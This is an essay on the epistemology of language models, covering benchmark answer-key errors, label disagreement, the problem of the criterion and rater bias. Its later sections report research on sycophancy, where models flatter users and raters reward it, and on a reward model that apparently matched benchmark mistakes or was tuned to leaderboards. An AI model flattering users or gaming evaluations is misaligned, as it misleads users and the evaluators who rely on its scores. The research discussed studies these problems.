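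In the forthcoming article *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, Baggio argues that AI systems can originate knowledge as well as relay it. The main example is a hypothetical medical chatbot that suggests a rare neurological disease to doctors who have failed to diagnose a patient for five years. The chatbot also recommends an antibody test, which makes the example less persuasive, because doctors with a positive result would no longer be relying on the chatbot's word. Baggio also cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which found structures that biologists had long been unable to determine. But AlphaFold learned from laboratory measurements of proteins rather than from what people had written about them.

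Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, denies that the beliefs people get from chatbots are based on testimony. If this is right, the transmission view wouldn't apply to chatbots, but their reliability would be the same.

Other writers think models can only pass on information. According to *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025), models transmit information that people have already reasoned out, without access to the reasons, so they will reproduce any errors in it. The online essay *Large Language Epistemology* compares a model to someone who has never left a spaceship but has studied Earth's forests in a huge library. This person would be reliable when repeating what they had read but would almost certainly go wrong when drawing conclusions from it. The essay infers that a model can be no more reliable than the literature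 it draws on.

### Joining facts from separate sources

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two groups of medical papers that didn't cite each other. One group was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. Those papers reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick, their platelets clumped too easily and their blood vessels narrowed too readily. The other group reported that fish oil thinned the blood, made platelets less likely to clump and helped keep blood vessels open. Swanson combined these findings to propose fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, which no paper had done before.

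Swanson examined no patients and ran no experiments. He drew a sensible conclusion about Raynaud's syndrome from published research that didn't state it, but he couldn't test it by reading. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that fish oil helped people whose syndrome had no underlying cause, but not those who had it because of another disease.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes the effects of past corrections from the ability to receive new ones. Text can carry the effects of past corrections because researchers have already found and removed many errors from what they write. But a model with nothing except text cannot learn of a new mismatch between its answer and the world. It might propose fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome, but it couldn't discover that the treatment fails for some patients. A model that can search for new papers or run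 a program can learn of such mismatches, though only for tasks where that kind of evidence helps.

Abreu and colleagues tested whether a language model combines facts from separate sources, which they call "skill generalisation". They reused their fictional world, but each simulated expert now knew only one area and made no mistakes. Each test question took two steps to answer, such as where the director of a certain film was born. One expert knew who directed the film and another knew where that person was born, but no expert knew both.

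Write $g(a, r)$ for the answer to a one-step question, where $a$ is a person or thing and $r$ is a relation such as "director of". The answer to a two-step question is then

$$g\big(g(a, r_1),\, r_2\big)$$

A model could memorise the answer to every two-step question it sees in training, or it could learn to apply $g$ twice. If there are enough of these questions, applying $g$ twice is the simpler solution, and Abreu and colleagues suggest that training tends to favour simpler solutions. Unlike memorising, applying $g$ twice also works on questions the model hasn't seen.

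A model with a billion parameters was trained on 6 million paragraphs of single facts, along with 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew, to show it what two-step questions look like. It then got nearly all the one-step questions right, but only 34% of the two-step questions that no expert could answer. Simple shortcuts, such as always naming the most common birthplace, would have got 20% right.

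Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, but the supply is limited because each expert knows only so many. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised accuracy to 37%, while varying the wording of the two-step examples made no difference. The largest gain came from having the model write out the intermediate step, naming the director before giving the birthplace, which raised accuracy to over 60%.

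If shortcuts gave the model the right answer to 20 of every 100 questions, it was combining facts on about 14 of the other 80 when it answered immediately, and on more than 40 when it wrote out the intermediate step. Once the model has written the director's name, some expert could have answered the remaining question, so the problem becomes skill selection again. The model was tiny by current standards, so its scores don't show how well today's chatbots would do. But Abreu and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models also had often learned both facts but failed to combine them, and increasing their size didn't close the gap.

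### Interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge

Cunningham describes three more ways in which a model trained on people's answers could do better than any of those people.

The first is interpolation, or filling in between what different people know. Suppose one resident knows a mountain road is 300 metres above sea level at kilometre 2, and another knows it is at 500 metres at kilometre 6. Each assumes the rest of the road is at the same height. At kilometre 3, where the road is really at 345 metres, the residents would guess 300 and 500. The average of their guesses, 400, is worse than the first resident's guess. A model that draws a straight line between the two known points gets 350, closer than either resident. This meets Cunningham's super-strong standard on that question, but only because the road climbs fairly steadily. If there were a cliff at kilometre 5, the line could be badly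 wrong.

GPT-3's use of Catalan is a real example. It answered questions in Catalan fairly well, although the language made up only about 0.02% of its training text. Cunningham infers that it could answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. In 2023 he had not found a clear-cut question that a model could answer and no human could. Models have since produced machine-checked proofs of statements that nobody had managed to prove, though their training went well beyond imitation.

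Priors are the assumptions that someone brings to the data. If a model's priors suit a subject better than people's do, it could find a pattern in their observations that they had missed. Its answers would then depend on how the prompt was worded. Cunningham contrasts asking a model where Venus will be on 16 June with having it complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". The likely answer to the question is what a person would say, including any mistakes in that person's theory, while the likely completion of the sentence is what an observer would write down, which depends on where Venus really is. A model that had learned the true pattern would therefore complete the sentence more accurately than it answered the question.

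Cunningham knew of no clear example of a language model outperforming people in this way. The models that learned from orbital trajectories without learning Newton's mechanics are evidence that it doesn't happen automatically. But research going back to the 1950s found that a much simpler method, a linear formula using a few measurements, could make better clinical judgements than experts.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without being able to state it. An experienced editor may recognize the better of two summaries without being able to explain how she knows, or to write one as good as the best she has seen. A model that learns to predict thousands of her choices can then look for the summary she would rate highest. Cunningham cites a study in which people preferred the summaries of a model trained this way to human-written ones 70% of the time. He cautions that the human writers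 may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted. A model trained on an editor's choices also learns her mistakes, so its summaries may please her without being more accurate.

### Recalling an answer and working one out

If you ask a chatbot whether there are infinitely many prime numbers, it can answer yes immediately. It can also give Euclid's proof on request, but it probably didn't use the proof to reach its first answer. The model had learned from many documents that state the fact. Most people who know it also read it somewhere without going through the proof.

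When a model writes out its working before answering, it predicts each step from the ones before it, so the final answer is more likely to depend on the reasoning. But sometimes the model would have given the same answer anyway, and the working only makes the answer look reasoned.

Recall and reasoning go wrong on different questions. Recall is good when many reliable sources have answered the question, and poor when none have or when most sources share a misconception. Reasoning depends on the facts it starts from and on every step after that. If each step in a chain of ten is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right only about 60% of the time. Recall is therefore safer for well-documented facts, such as the capital of Switzerland.

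Reasoning does better when sources get a conclusion wrong but the facts behind it right. Many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Sources disagree much less about the wall's width, roughly 6 metres, or the distance to the Moon, about 384,000 kilometres. From these two figures, a model can work out that seeing the wall from the Moon would be like seeing a human hair from about 5 kilometres away. It could reach the right answer even if every source that discussed the question was wrong.

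### When consistent sources disagree

Reasoning from several facts works only if the facts are compatible, and a vote doesn't guarantee that they are. Suppose a customer sues a builder, and three judges must decide whether there was a contract ($p$) and whether the builder broke its terms ($q$). The customer should win if $p$ and $q$ are both true.

| | $p$: there was a contract | $q$: the builder broke its terms | $p$ and $q$: the customer should win |
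|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent. But the majority accepts that there was a contract and that the builder broke it, while rejecting the conclusion that follows. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. At least one of the three majority verdicts must be false, whatever happened.

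The court could vote on $p$ and $q$ separately and deduce the result, or vote on the result directly. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are each as likely to be true as false, and each judge is right about each of them 70% of the time, with all errors independent. With three judges, both methods are right 81% of the time. With eleven, deduction is right 92% of the time and the direct vote 86%. With a very large number of judges, deduction is almost always right, but the direct vote is right only 75% of the time. The direct vote goes wrong whenever $p$ and $q$ are both true, because only 49% of the judges get both right, so most reject the correct conclusion.

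A model can recall the most common conclusion, like a court that votes on the result, or recall the separate facts and reason from them, like a court that deduces the result. Reasoning can therefore be more reliable than recall when there are enough independent sources, even if the sources are equally good at judging each fact.

In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) proposed that the discursive dilemma partly explains why language models contradict themselves. If a model's confidence in each sentence reflects the share of sources that assert it, the result is in effect a separate vote on every sentence. One model they tried put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

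Betz and Richardson tested the idea on 120 simulated societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 items, which we can think of as tennis players ranked by height. The authors wrote short arguments in an artificial language, for example that Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, so Anna is taller than Carla. The researchers then trained a separate model for each society on about 100,000 of its texts.

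Three authors are enough to cause trouble. Suppose that, from tallest to shortest, one ranks the players Anna, Ben, Carla, another Ben, Carla, Anna, and the third Carla, Anna, Ben. Two out of three then think that Anna is taller than Ben, two that Ben is taller than Carla, and two that Carla is taller than Anna. These statements can't all be true. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two lowest probabilities that a model gives to three such statements, Betz and Richardson count the model as inconsistent unless

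$$x_1 + x_2 \le 1$$

A model that copied the votes in this example would give each statement a probability of 2/3, so the sum would be 4/3 and the model would fail the test.

When most authors had a view about a comparison, the trained models' probabilities were close to the share of authors on each side. Some models failed up to one in five of the consistency tests. Models tended to fail more often when their society's votes were more inconsistent (correlation 0.54). This supports the explanation but leaves most of the variation between models unexplained.

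Betz and Richardson then trained the models on their own inferences. They prompted each model with statements it gave a high probability, had it continue the text, trained it on the sentences it produced, and repeated this 600 times. In one group of models, originally trained on texts from societies of 15 authors who disagreed a lot, the failure rate fell from roughly 15% to less than 4%. Further training on the societies' original texts brought no comparable improvement, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

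This probably happened because the models had learned how to argue from authors who disagreed about the facts. A model would sometimes start from two statements it rated as probable and write a conclusion it had rated as improbable. Training on that conclusion raised the model's rating of it, which made the model's answers more consistent with each other. The changes became smaller over time.

These results show that a model can become more consistent by training on its own inferences, but not that it becomes more accurate. The simulated players had no true heights, so no author's ranking was right or wrong. A model that reversed every ranking would be just as consistent. The same problem affects any method that trains models without labels by rewarding consistent answers. Betz and Richardson leave open how much of the inconsistency in models trained on ordinary language comes from the discursive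 dilemma.

Reynolds predicts that checking a model's answers against each other will help most where they are inconsistent, and that looking things up will help most where the model lacks a record of the facts. In the example of the three cities, the model needs to look things up. Reversing any one of its three claims would make them consistent, but none of those changes would give the correct order, which from north to south is Berlin, Warsaw, Paris. The model would have to reverse two claims, and it would need a map or another source to know which two.

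## When the answer key is wrong, and when there is nothing beyond it

When a model's answer differs from the answer key, there are three possibilities. The model may be wrong, as when it names Zurich as the capital of Switzerland. The key may be wrong, as writer A's guidebook was about the north light. Or there may be no fact beyond what people think, as with whether a joke is funny. The model loses the point in all three cases, because marking only checks whether the two answers match.

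### What a faulty key does to scores

Suppose each question has $k$ options. A model is right with probability $a$ and the key with probability $q$. Their errors are independent, and wrong answers fall evenly on the $k-1$ wrong options. The model's expected score is then

$$aq + \frac{(1-a)(1-q)}{k-1}$$

The first term is the chance that the model and the key are both right, and the second is the chance that they give the same wrong answer. With four options, a model that is right 95% of the time scores about 76% against a key that is right 80% of the time. A perfect model would score 80%. A model that copied the key, including its mistakes, would score 100% but be right only 80% of the time.

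As long as the errors are independent, a faulty answer key shrinks the differences between models' scores but keeps the models in the right order. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds $q-(1-q)/(k-1)$ points to the score, or about 0.73 in this example, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores about 73%.

The models' order can change when one of them shares the key's mistakes. Suppose a second model gives the right answer to 90% of the questions where the key is right, and repeats the key's mistake on 60% of those where it is wrong. It scores $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 84\%$, well ahead of the first model. But it can't be right on more than 80% of the questions. This could easily happen, because the people who write answer keys have often read the same textbooks as the people who wrote the corpus. If developers reward a model in post-training for matching a faulty key,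 then on the questions the key gets wrong, the model gets more reward for learning the key's mistakes than for being right.

The first model differs from the key on about 24% of the questions, and the formula implies that it is right on about four fifths of those. As models improve, errors in the key will account for a growing share of their apparent failures.

### The physics audit

In 2026 leading models still scored low on several tests of advanced physics, which didn't match the experience of physicists who used them. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty members and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, review questions from six of these tests. The reviewers looked for three kinds of error. In a model error, the question and answer key are sound and the model is wrong. In a grader error, the model is right, but the grader (the program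 or model that compares its answer with the key) doesn't recognise the match. In a benchmark error, the key is wrong or the question is defective, for example because it omits an assumption the answer depends on.

The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with scores averaged over four or five attempts per question.

| Test | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
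|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Of the 308 errors, 63% were in the questions or answer keys, 31% were in the grading and 6% were the model's. That total combines two kinds of count. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the reviewers counted defective questions whether or not the model had lost marks on them. For the other four tests, they looked only at the 250 answers that the grader had rejected, 12 of which were due to model errors.

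Some of the errors are easy to confirm without trusting the reviewers. When asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, the model gave $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, where $P$ is the weight of a ball, and the key was $\sqrt{6}P/18$. These are equal, but the grader gave the model no credit. On a question about the angles between stars, the key was $-\sqrt{2}$ and the model's answer was $2-\sqrt{2}$. The question was about the ratio of two quantities of the form $1-\cos\theta$, neither of which can be negative, so the key had to be wrong. Another question was how long an electron had been in flight. The key was 33 nanoseconds, although the question included no information about timing or distance.

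The model's real errors often came at the last step. On one question, it found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 correctly in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. On four of the tests, the reviewers saw only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, with up to five attempts on two tests and one attempt on the other two. If the key was wrong and the model had given the same wrong answer, the reviewers didn't see the question, so the audit could find errors that had lowered the model's score but not errors that had raised it.

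Ansari and colleagues also removed defective questions from those four tests instead of repairing them. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the model originally scored 47.3% on 202 questions, or about 95 right answers. If all 95 were among the 116 questions that remained, the score would be 82%, so removing questions could account for the whole rise to 78.7%. Removing a question that has no right answer is reasonable, but the new score then depends on whether the reviewers were right about the 86 removed questions. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved these questions but lost the mark because the key was wrong.

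CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, provides better evidence. Experts repaired 29 of the 30 defective questions, removed only one, and used the same grader before and after. The score still rose by 26 points. The repairs could have made some questions easier, although the reviewers were supposed to add only what each question needed to have a unique answer.

CritPt is the most puzzling case. Its official answers aren't public, so the reviewers worked out their own for the 56 questions they had the expertise to check. With the original wording, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on those questions, whereas Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% on all 70. The 14 unchecked questions can't explain the gap, because the model would have scored 66% overall even if it had failed all of them. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, but they couldn't confirm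 this for individual questions without the official answers. They mention that Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and that its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version.

The correction also rests on human judgement, like the original keys. Physics PhD students reviewed the 250 rejected answers after seeing an AI-generated preliminary review of each case. Two students reviewed 196 of the cases and disagreed on 56 of them, or 29%, which a third review then decided. In 34 of these disagreements, one student blamed the question or key and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22, or 11% of the 196 cases, the students disagreed about whether the model was at fault. The true rate of doubtful cases could be higher, because two students who have read the same AI-generated review aren't independent.

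### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

The star question comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects. To build it, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025) accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and then had experts review them. The reviewers didn't have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

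According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions against published papers, and found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. Phan and colleagues then ran their own check, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across all subjects and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure was 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count against an answer.

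Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for combining experts' opinions, not from any dispute about chemistry. Suppose three experts review a flawless question, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to it. At least one will object 14% of the time, but two or more will object less than 1% of the time. Counting every lone objection therefore exaggerates the number of errors, while requiring a majority misses errors that only one of the three knows enough to notice. FutureHouse's standard can also misjudge a question, because a published paper can be wrong and the answer key right.

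The physics audit produced a much higher figure for its part of the same test. It found defects in 86 of 202 questions, or 43%, without examining the questions the model had got right. Ansari and colleagues counted missing assumptions as defects, and a reviewer who guessed what the author meant might have passed many of those questions.

Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 of the keys are wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time, and never makes the same mistake as the key, will match 760 of the 950 correct keys. Throwing out those 760 questions leaves 190 with correct keys and all 50 with wrong ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, more than half of the remaining keys would be wrong. Test makers who want questions that are hard for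 the best current models therefore have to check their keys much more carefully than for an ordinary exam.

### Finding wrong keys from models' answers

Expert reviews are slow, and errors can spread in the meantime. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found that test makers often build new tests from older ones and copy the wrong keys along with the questions. Other errors came from automatic rules for writing keys. In one set of paired answers about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

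Land and Bikel looked for wrong answer keys among about 21,000 questions from seven tests, using the answers of 114 models. Stronger models are more likely to match the key on a sound question, but often less likely to match it when the key is wrong. They therefore fitted two curves to the models' answers to each question, one on the assumption that an arbitrarily strong model would always match the key and the other on the assumption that it never would. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong keys.

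That 95% needs some caution, because the verdicts on the keys came from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models. The method has the same weakness as Dawid and Skene's way of rating clerks. It estimates which models are strong mainly from how well they match the keys, then treats the strong models' shared opinion as evidence against particular keys. If strong models share a misconception, a correct key will look wrong. The method is a good way to choose which questions an expert should look at first, but it can't replace the expert.

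It also identified a real model that matched wrong keys unusually often. Skywork-Reward V2 is a reward model, which developers use to predict which of several answers people would prefer. It agreed with 78% of the wrong keys that Land and Bikel detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data included 40 million pairs of answers, drawn partly from the public collections that such tests also use. It may have learned the tests' mistakes directly, or its developers may have adjusted it until it did well on those tests. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which from its answers alone, and either would look like good judgement on a leaderboard.

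### When people's judgement settles the answer

Phan and colleagues prohibited subjective and moral questions so that every question would have an answer independent of opinion. Many questions people ask chatbots, like whether an email sounds rude or which of two slogans is catchier, have no such answer.

One way to identify these questions is to ask whether everyone could be wrong. Everyone could be wrong about the height of a lighthouse, because people's judgement is evidence of the height but doesn't determine it. But readers' judgement does determine what a sentence means to them. If all English speakers take "I could care less" to mean that the speaker doesn't care, then that is what it means, even though the words suggest the opposite. Similarly, if a remark offends everyone who hears it, they can't all be wrong that it is offensive to them.

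Cunningham makes a related distinction between internal and external properties in *The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication* (2023). Whether a post is offensive is an internal property, because people can tell by looking at it, while whether it is accurate is external, because that depends on things outside the post. When human judgement defines the right answer, a model can't, by definition, be more reliable than average human judgement.

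A model can still be more reliable than any individual. Suppose five colleagues rate the rudeness of an email from 0 to 10 and give it 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. If the right answer is the office's average rating, it is 5. A model that predicts 5 is exactly right, while every colleague is off by at least a point. Among Cunningham's four benchmarks, the averaged answer now has zero error, so nothing can beat it, but the average person and the best single person still make errors.

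A key can also be wrong about what people think. Suppose 60% of a newspaper's readers would find a certain headline offensive, and the key records the majority view of five readers picked at random. About 32% of the time, at least three of the five won't be offended, so the key will be wrong about the majority of readers. A model that has learned from thousands of readers' letters could be right more often than this key, and it would lose marks for it. (Which people should be asked is a further problem.)

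Test makers sometimes decide the correct answers without asking anybody else. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) examined ten tests by having people answer questions from them, and criticises the lack of human-validated labels. If a test is supposed to measure whether a model interprets a story as people do, the test's author can get the answer wrong just as the model can.

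Some questions combine both kinds of judgement. LIBOR was an interest rate used in many loan contracts. As the online essay *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* explains, it was an average of estimates submitted by banks, not a true market rate. The published average settled how much a borrower owed, but each bank was supposed to estimate its own borrowing costs and could be wrong or lie about them.

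People also disagree about which questions belong in this category. Many philosophers think that everyone could be wrong about a moral question, as nearly everyone in some societies was about slavery. If so, an answer key for moral questions would be an estimate that might be completely mistaken. Others think that morality depends in some way on human attitudes, which limits how wrong everyone could be. On that view, the key might be closer to a survey.

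### Human label variation

Even when judgement settles the answer, people may judge differently. Test makers usually take a majority vote and discard the other answers. The computational linguist Barbara Plank criticised this practice in 2022 and called the differences "human label variation". As Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) summarise her argument in *Position*, some differences are mistakes by people who weren't paying attention or didn't know enough. Others arise because the wording is ambiguous, because several answers are correct, or because people have different opinions or cultural backgrounds. Plank argued for keeping the second kind as information about the question instead of removing it as noise.

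Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, put this into practice with 300 TikTok posts about a German state election, all of which TikTok had removed. Human annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about each post. Ruiz and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Agreement was 0.81 on whether a post was political, but only 0.48 on whether it was intolerant and 0.38 on whether it encouraged thoughtful reflection.

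When alpha was at least 0.667, a conventional threshold, they marked the models against the majority answer. On the other questions, they compared the share of annotators who answered yes with the share of yes answers in a model's five attempts. If three out of five annotators find a post intolerant, the ideal model answers yes 60% of the time. A model that answers yes every time would get full marks against the majority answer but would be off by 40 percentage points on this measure.

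Larger models generally did better on the questions people agreed about, but not always on the others. For intolerance, the average squared error was 0.17 for a medium-sized version of Google's Gemma 3 and 0.31 for the largest. Answering "50%" about every post would have been more accurate than the largest model, because the squared error of that answer can never exceed 0.25. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that post-training makes models too confident, so that they give the same answer on every attempt even when people are divided. They tested only two families of models on one set of posts, so the pattern might be different for other models or subjects.

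Predicting the spread of opinion is the right aim when there is no fact beyond people's opinions. Low agreement is a reason to look more closely at a question, but it doesn't show whether there is such a fact. The physics students disagreed on 29% of the cases they both reviewed, but nobody would conclude that the correct energy of a magnetic system is a matter of opinion. High agreement doesn't settle the question either, since everyone may agree that a joke is funny, and its funniness still consists in people finding it funny.

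Some questions are worth asking even though they have no single best answer. Land and Bikel found pairs of nearly equivalent answers where the choice of which to mark as correct was arbitrary. They suggest that such pairs may be harmless in training, where the noise averages out over many examples, but make poor test questions because each test question affects how the models are ranked.

### Whether every ground truth is a human construction

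Högberg and colleagues argue more generally that every ground truth is a human construction and not an objective truth. Someone has to decide what to measure, what equipment to use, which categories to apply, and whose labels to accept. Different decisions would have produced a different ground truth, and the people who later use a ground truth often don't know what decisions went into it.

They apply this even to direct measurements. In one study, researchers cataloguing new craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had one photograph of the spot without the crater and a later one with it. Some fresh craters probably didn't qualify because nobody had taken the earlier photograph. In another study, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain was right 74% of the time. The researchers regrouped the terrain into five broader types and trained a new model, which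 was right 92% of the time. Högberg and colleagues point out that neither set of categories is the right one until we know what it is for. Someone choosing a landing site for a rover might need all 14 types.

A third example is a widely used mushroom dataset. Its labels came from a field guide, and the edibility of some species was unknown. The people who prepared the data put those species in the poisonous class and did not record which ones they were. Researchers have treated the two classes as ground truth ever since.

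These examples show that scores depend on choices that test makers should report. One key can still be more correct than another, because choosing a question doesn't fix its answer. The Mars researchers chose their definition of "fresh", but they couldn't choose which craters met it. The two sets of terrain types answer different questions, and both can be correct, just as a person can correctly give their address as Lyon or as France. With the mushrooms, "don't eat this" is good advice about a species nobody has tested, but "this is poisonous" may be false. A forager and a botanist would need different labels because they want to know different things.

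Högberg and colleagues don't draw the stronger conclusion. They ask whether the decision about the mushrooms introduced errors, and they call for better ground truths. Both would be pointless if all keys were equally correct. They recommend "situated reliability", which means saying in what context a model or key is reliable, and testing models against several ground truths for the same problem. Their position is weaker against the objection that some data sets are simply the best representation of natural facts. They reply that different choices would have led to a different ground truth. But two ground truths can differ and both be accurate, like the readings of two thermometers in different rooms.

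Researchers use "ground truth" in more than one sense. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, found that some mean the best available measure of something in the world, while others mean whatever the labellers wrote down. Still others reject a single standard and treat disagreement between labellers as useful training data. A key can't be wrong if it is only a record of the labels, but it can be wrong as a measure of the world, which is what people who rely on a model usually need the model to get right. In one study that Högberg and colleagues cite, undocumented processing of a public collection of MRI scans had made the task artificially easy, and performance dropped by 47% when researchers applied the model to newly collected scans.

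The physics keys are a simpler counterexample. People constructed both $-\sqrt{2}$ and $2-\sqrt{2}$ as answers to the question about the stars, and also chose the units, the notation and the question, but only one of the answers is correct. Even for questions that people's judgement settles, a key based on a thousand randomly chosen readers will usually be closer to what readers think than one based on five of the author's friends. The constructionist argument is strongest when a key reduces divided opinion to a single label. If 60% of readers find a headline offensive and 40% don't, both "offensive" and "not offensive" leave out the disagreement, and the test maker has to decide whether the question is about the majority, each reader, or how many people would object.

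## Choosing the judges

The physics tests needed a second group of experts to correct them, and someone had to decide that these experts' verdicts should replace the original answer keys. Whoever decided this was also acting as a judge, so we can ask what made their judgement good enough.

### The problem of the criterion

The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus described this circle in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* in about 200 AD. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* reduces it to two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell? Answering either seems to require answering the other first, because we have to compare judges' verdicts with some truths to find out which judges are reliable, and we need reliable judges to know those truths.

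The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the problem in the twentieth century. In *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982), he compares it with sorting apples. We can separate good apples from bad ones because we already know how a good apple looks and tastes. With beliefs, we are looking for the good ones and for a way to recognise them at the same time. Chisholm describes three responses.

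Particularists start with particular truths, such as "this is a hand", and use them to work out which methods are good. A developer who took this approach would collect questions whose answers nobody seriously doubts, choose judges who get them right, and trust those judges on harder questions. But judges who do well on easy questions may do badly on hard ones. If some of the developer's answers are wrong, the developer will also favour judges who share those mistakes.

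Chisholm uses "methodists" for people who start with a general rule and accept whatever follows from it. A developer might decide, for example, that the correct answer to a medical question is whatever most licensed doctors say. Chisholm objects that such a rule is very broad and completely arbitrary, since a methodist adopts it before having any truths to test it on. A developer who drops the rule when it produces an absurd answer is relying on a particular truth to judge the rule.

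Sceptics say that neither question can be answered. A developer who agreed could still report how often a model's answers match those of doctors or voters, but not how often the model is right. Chisholm replies that sceptics also make an assumption they can't support, namely that neither question can be answered independently of the other.

Chisholm preferred particularism because he thought we do know many things. He admitted that this assumes what the other two sides dispute, and he thought the problem had no solution. Other philosophers favour reflective equilibrium, in which we start with beliefs about both particular cases and methods, then revise whichever fit worst with the rest. The physics reviewers did roughly this when they rejected the impossible key to the question about the stars, though they generally expected experts to write good keys. Reflective equilibrium seems the most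 sensible way to build an answer key, although a set of mistakes can also fit together well.

### The general public

Nobody has to select the general public, so it is hard for a small group to arrange the verdict it wants. Many people in a large random sample have never met, so the mistakes they make separately mostly cancel. The public is the obvious judge of questions that people's judgement settles, such as whether a headline is offensive.

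On other questions, the problem is that people make the same mistakes. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that members of the public who were paid to judge how truthful statements were tended to overestimate their truthfulness, and that the more biased groups were generally also more confident. Giving extra weight to confident people could therefore make the verdict worse.

### Paid raters

Developers pay raters to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind of answer the raters prefer. Raters have some advantages over the public because developers can give them instructions and time to look things up, and can drop those who do badly on questions with known answers. But raters also reward qualities other than truth.

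*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reported that raters preferred more assertive answers and that assertiveness distorted their judgement of which answers contained errors. The raters also gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall scores.

People also tend to rate a reply more highly when it agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report two experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much. In the first, 804 people imagined being in a quarrel that readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be their fault. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. In both experiments,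 people rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality.

The published version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), added an experiment with 801 more people, some of whom believed a person had written the reply. They also preferred the sycophantic replies. Across the three experiments, these replies raised people's ratings of how right they had been by 25% to 62%. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated the two kinds of AI as equally objective, so they don't seem to have knowingly chosen flattery over honest advice.

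Flattery may sway people more when a reply is about their own quarrel than when it answers a stranger's question. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade how far each reply in three collections of real preferences supported what the user had said. They then checked whether people had chosen the more agreeable reply.

| Collection | Who chose | Chose the more agreeable reply | Replies equally agreeable | Chose the less agreeable reply |
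|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was modest in the first two collections and tiny in the third. It was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim. The collections differed most on false claims about moral and personal matters, where the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that models flatter people because raters generally like agreement. Much seems to depend on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to do.

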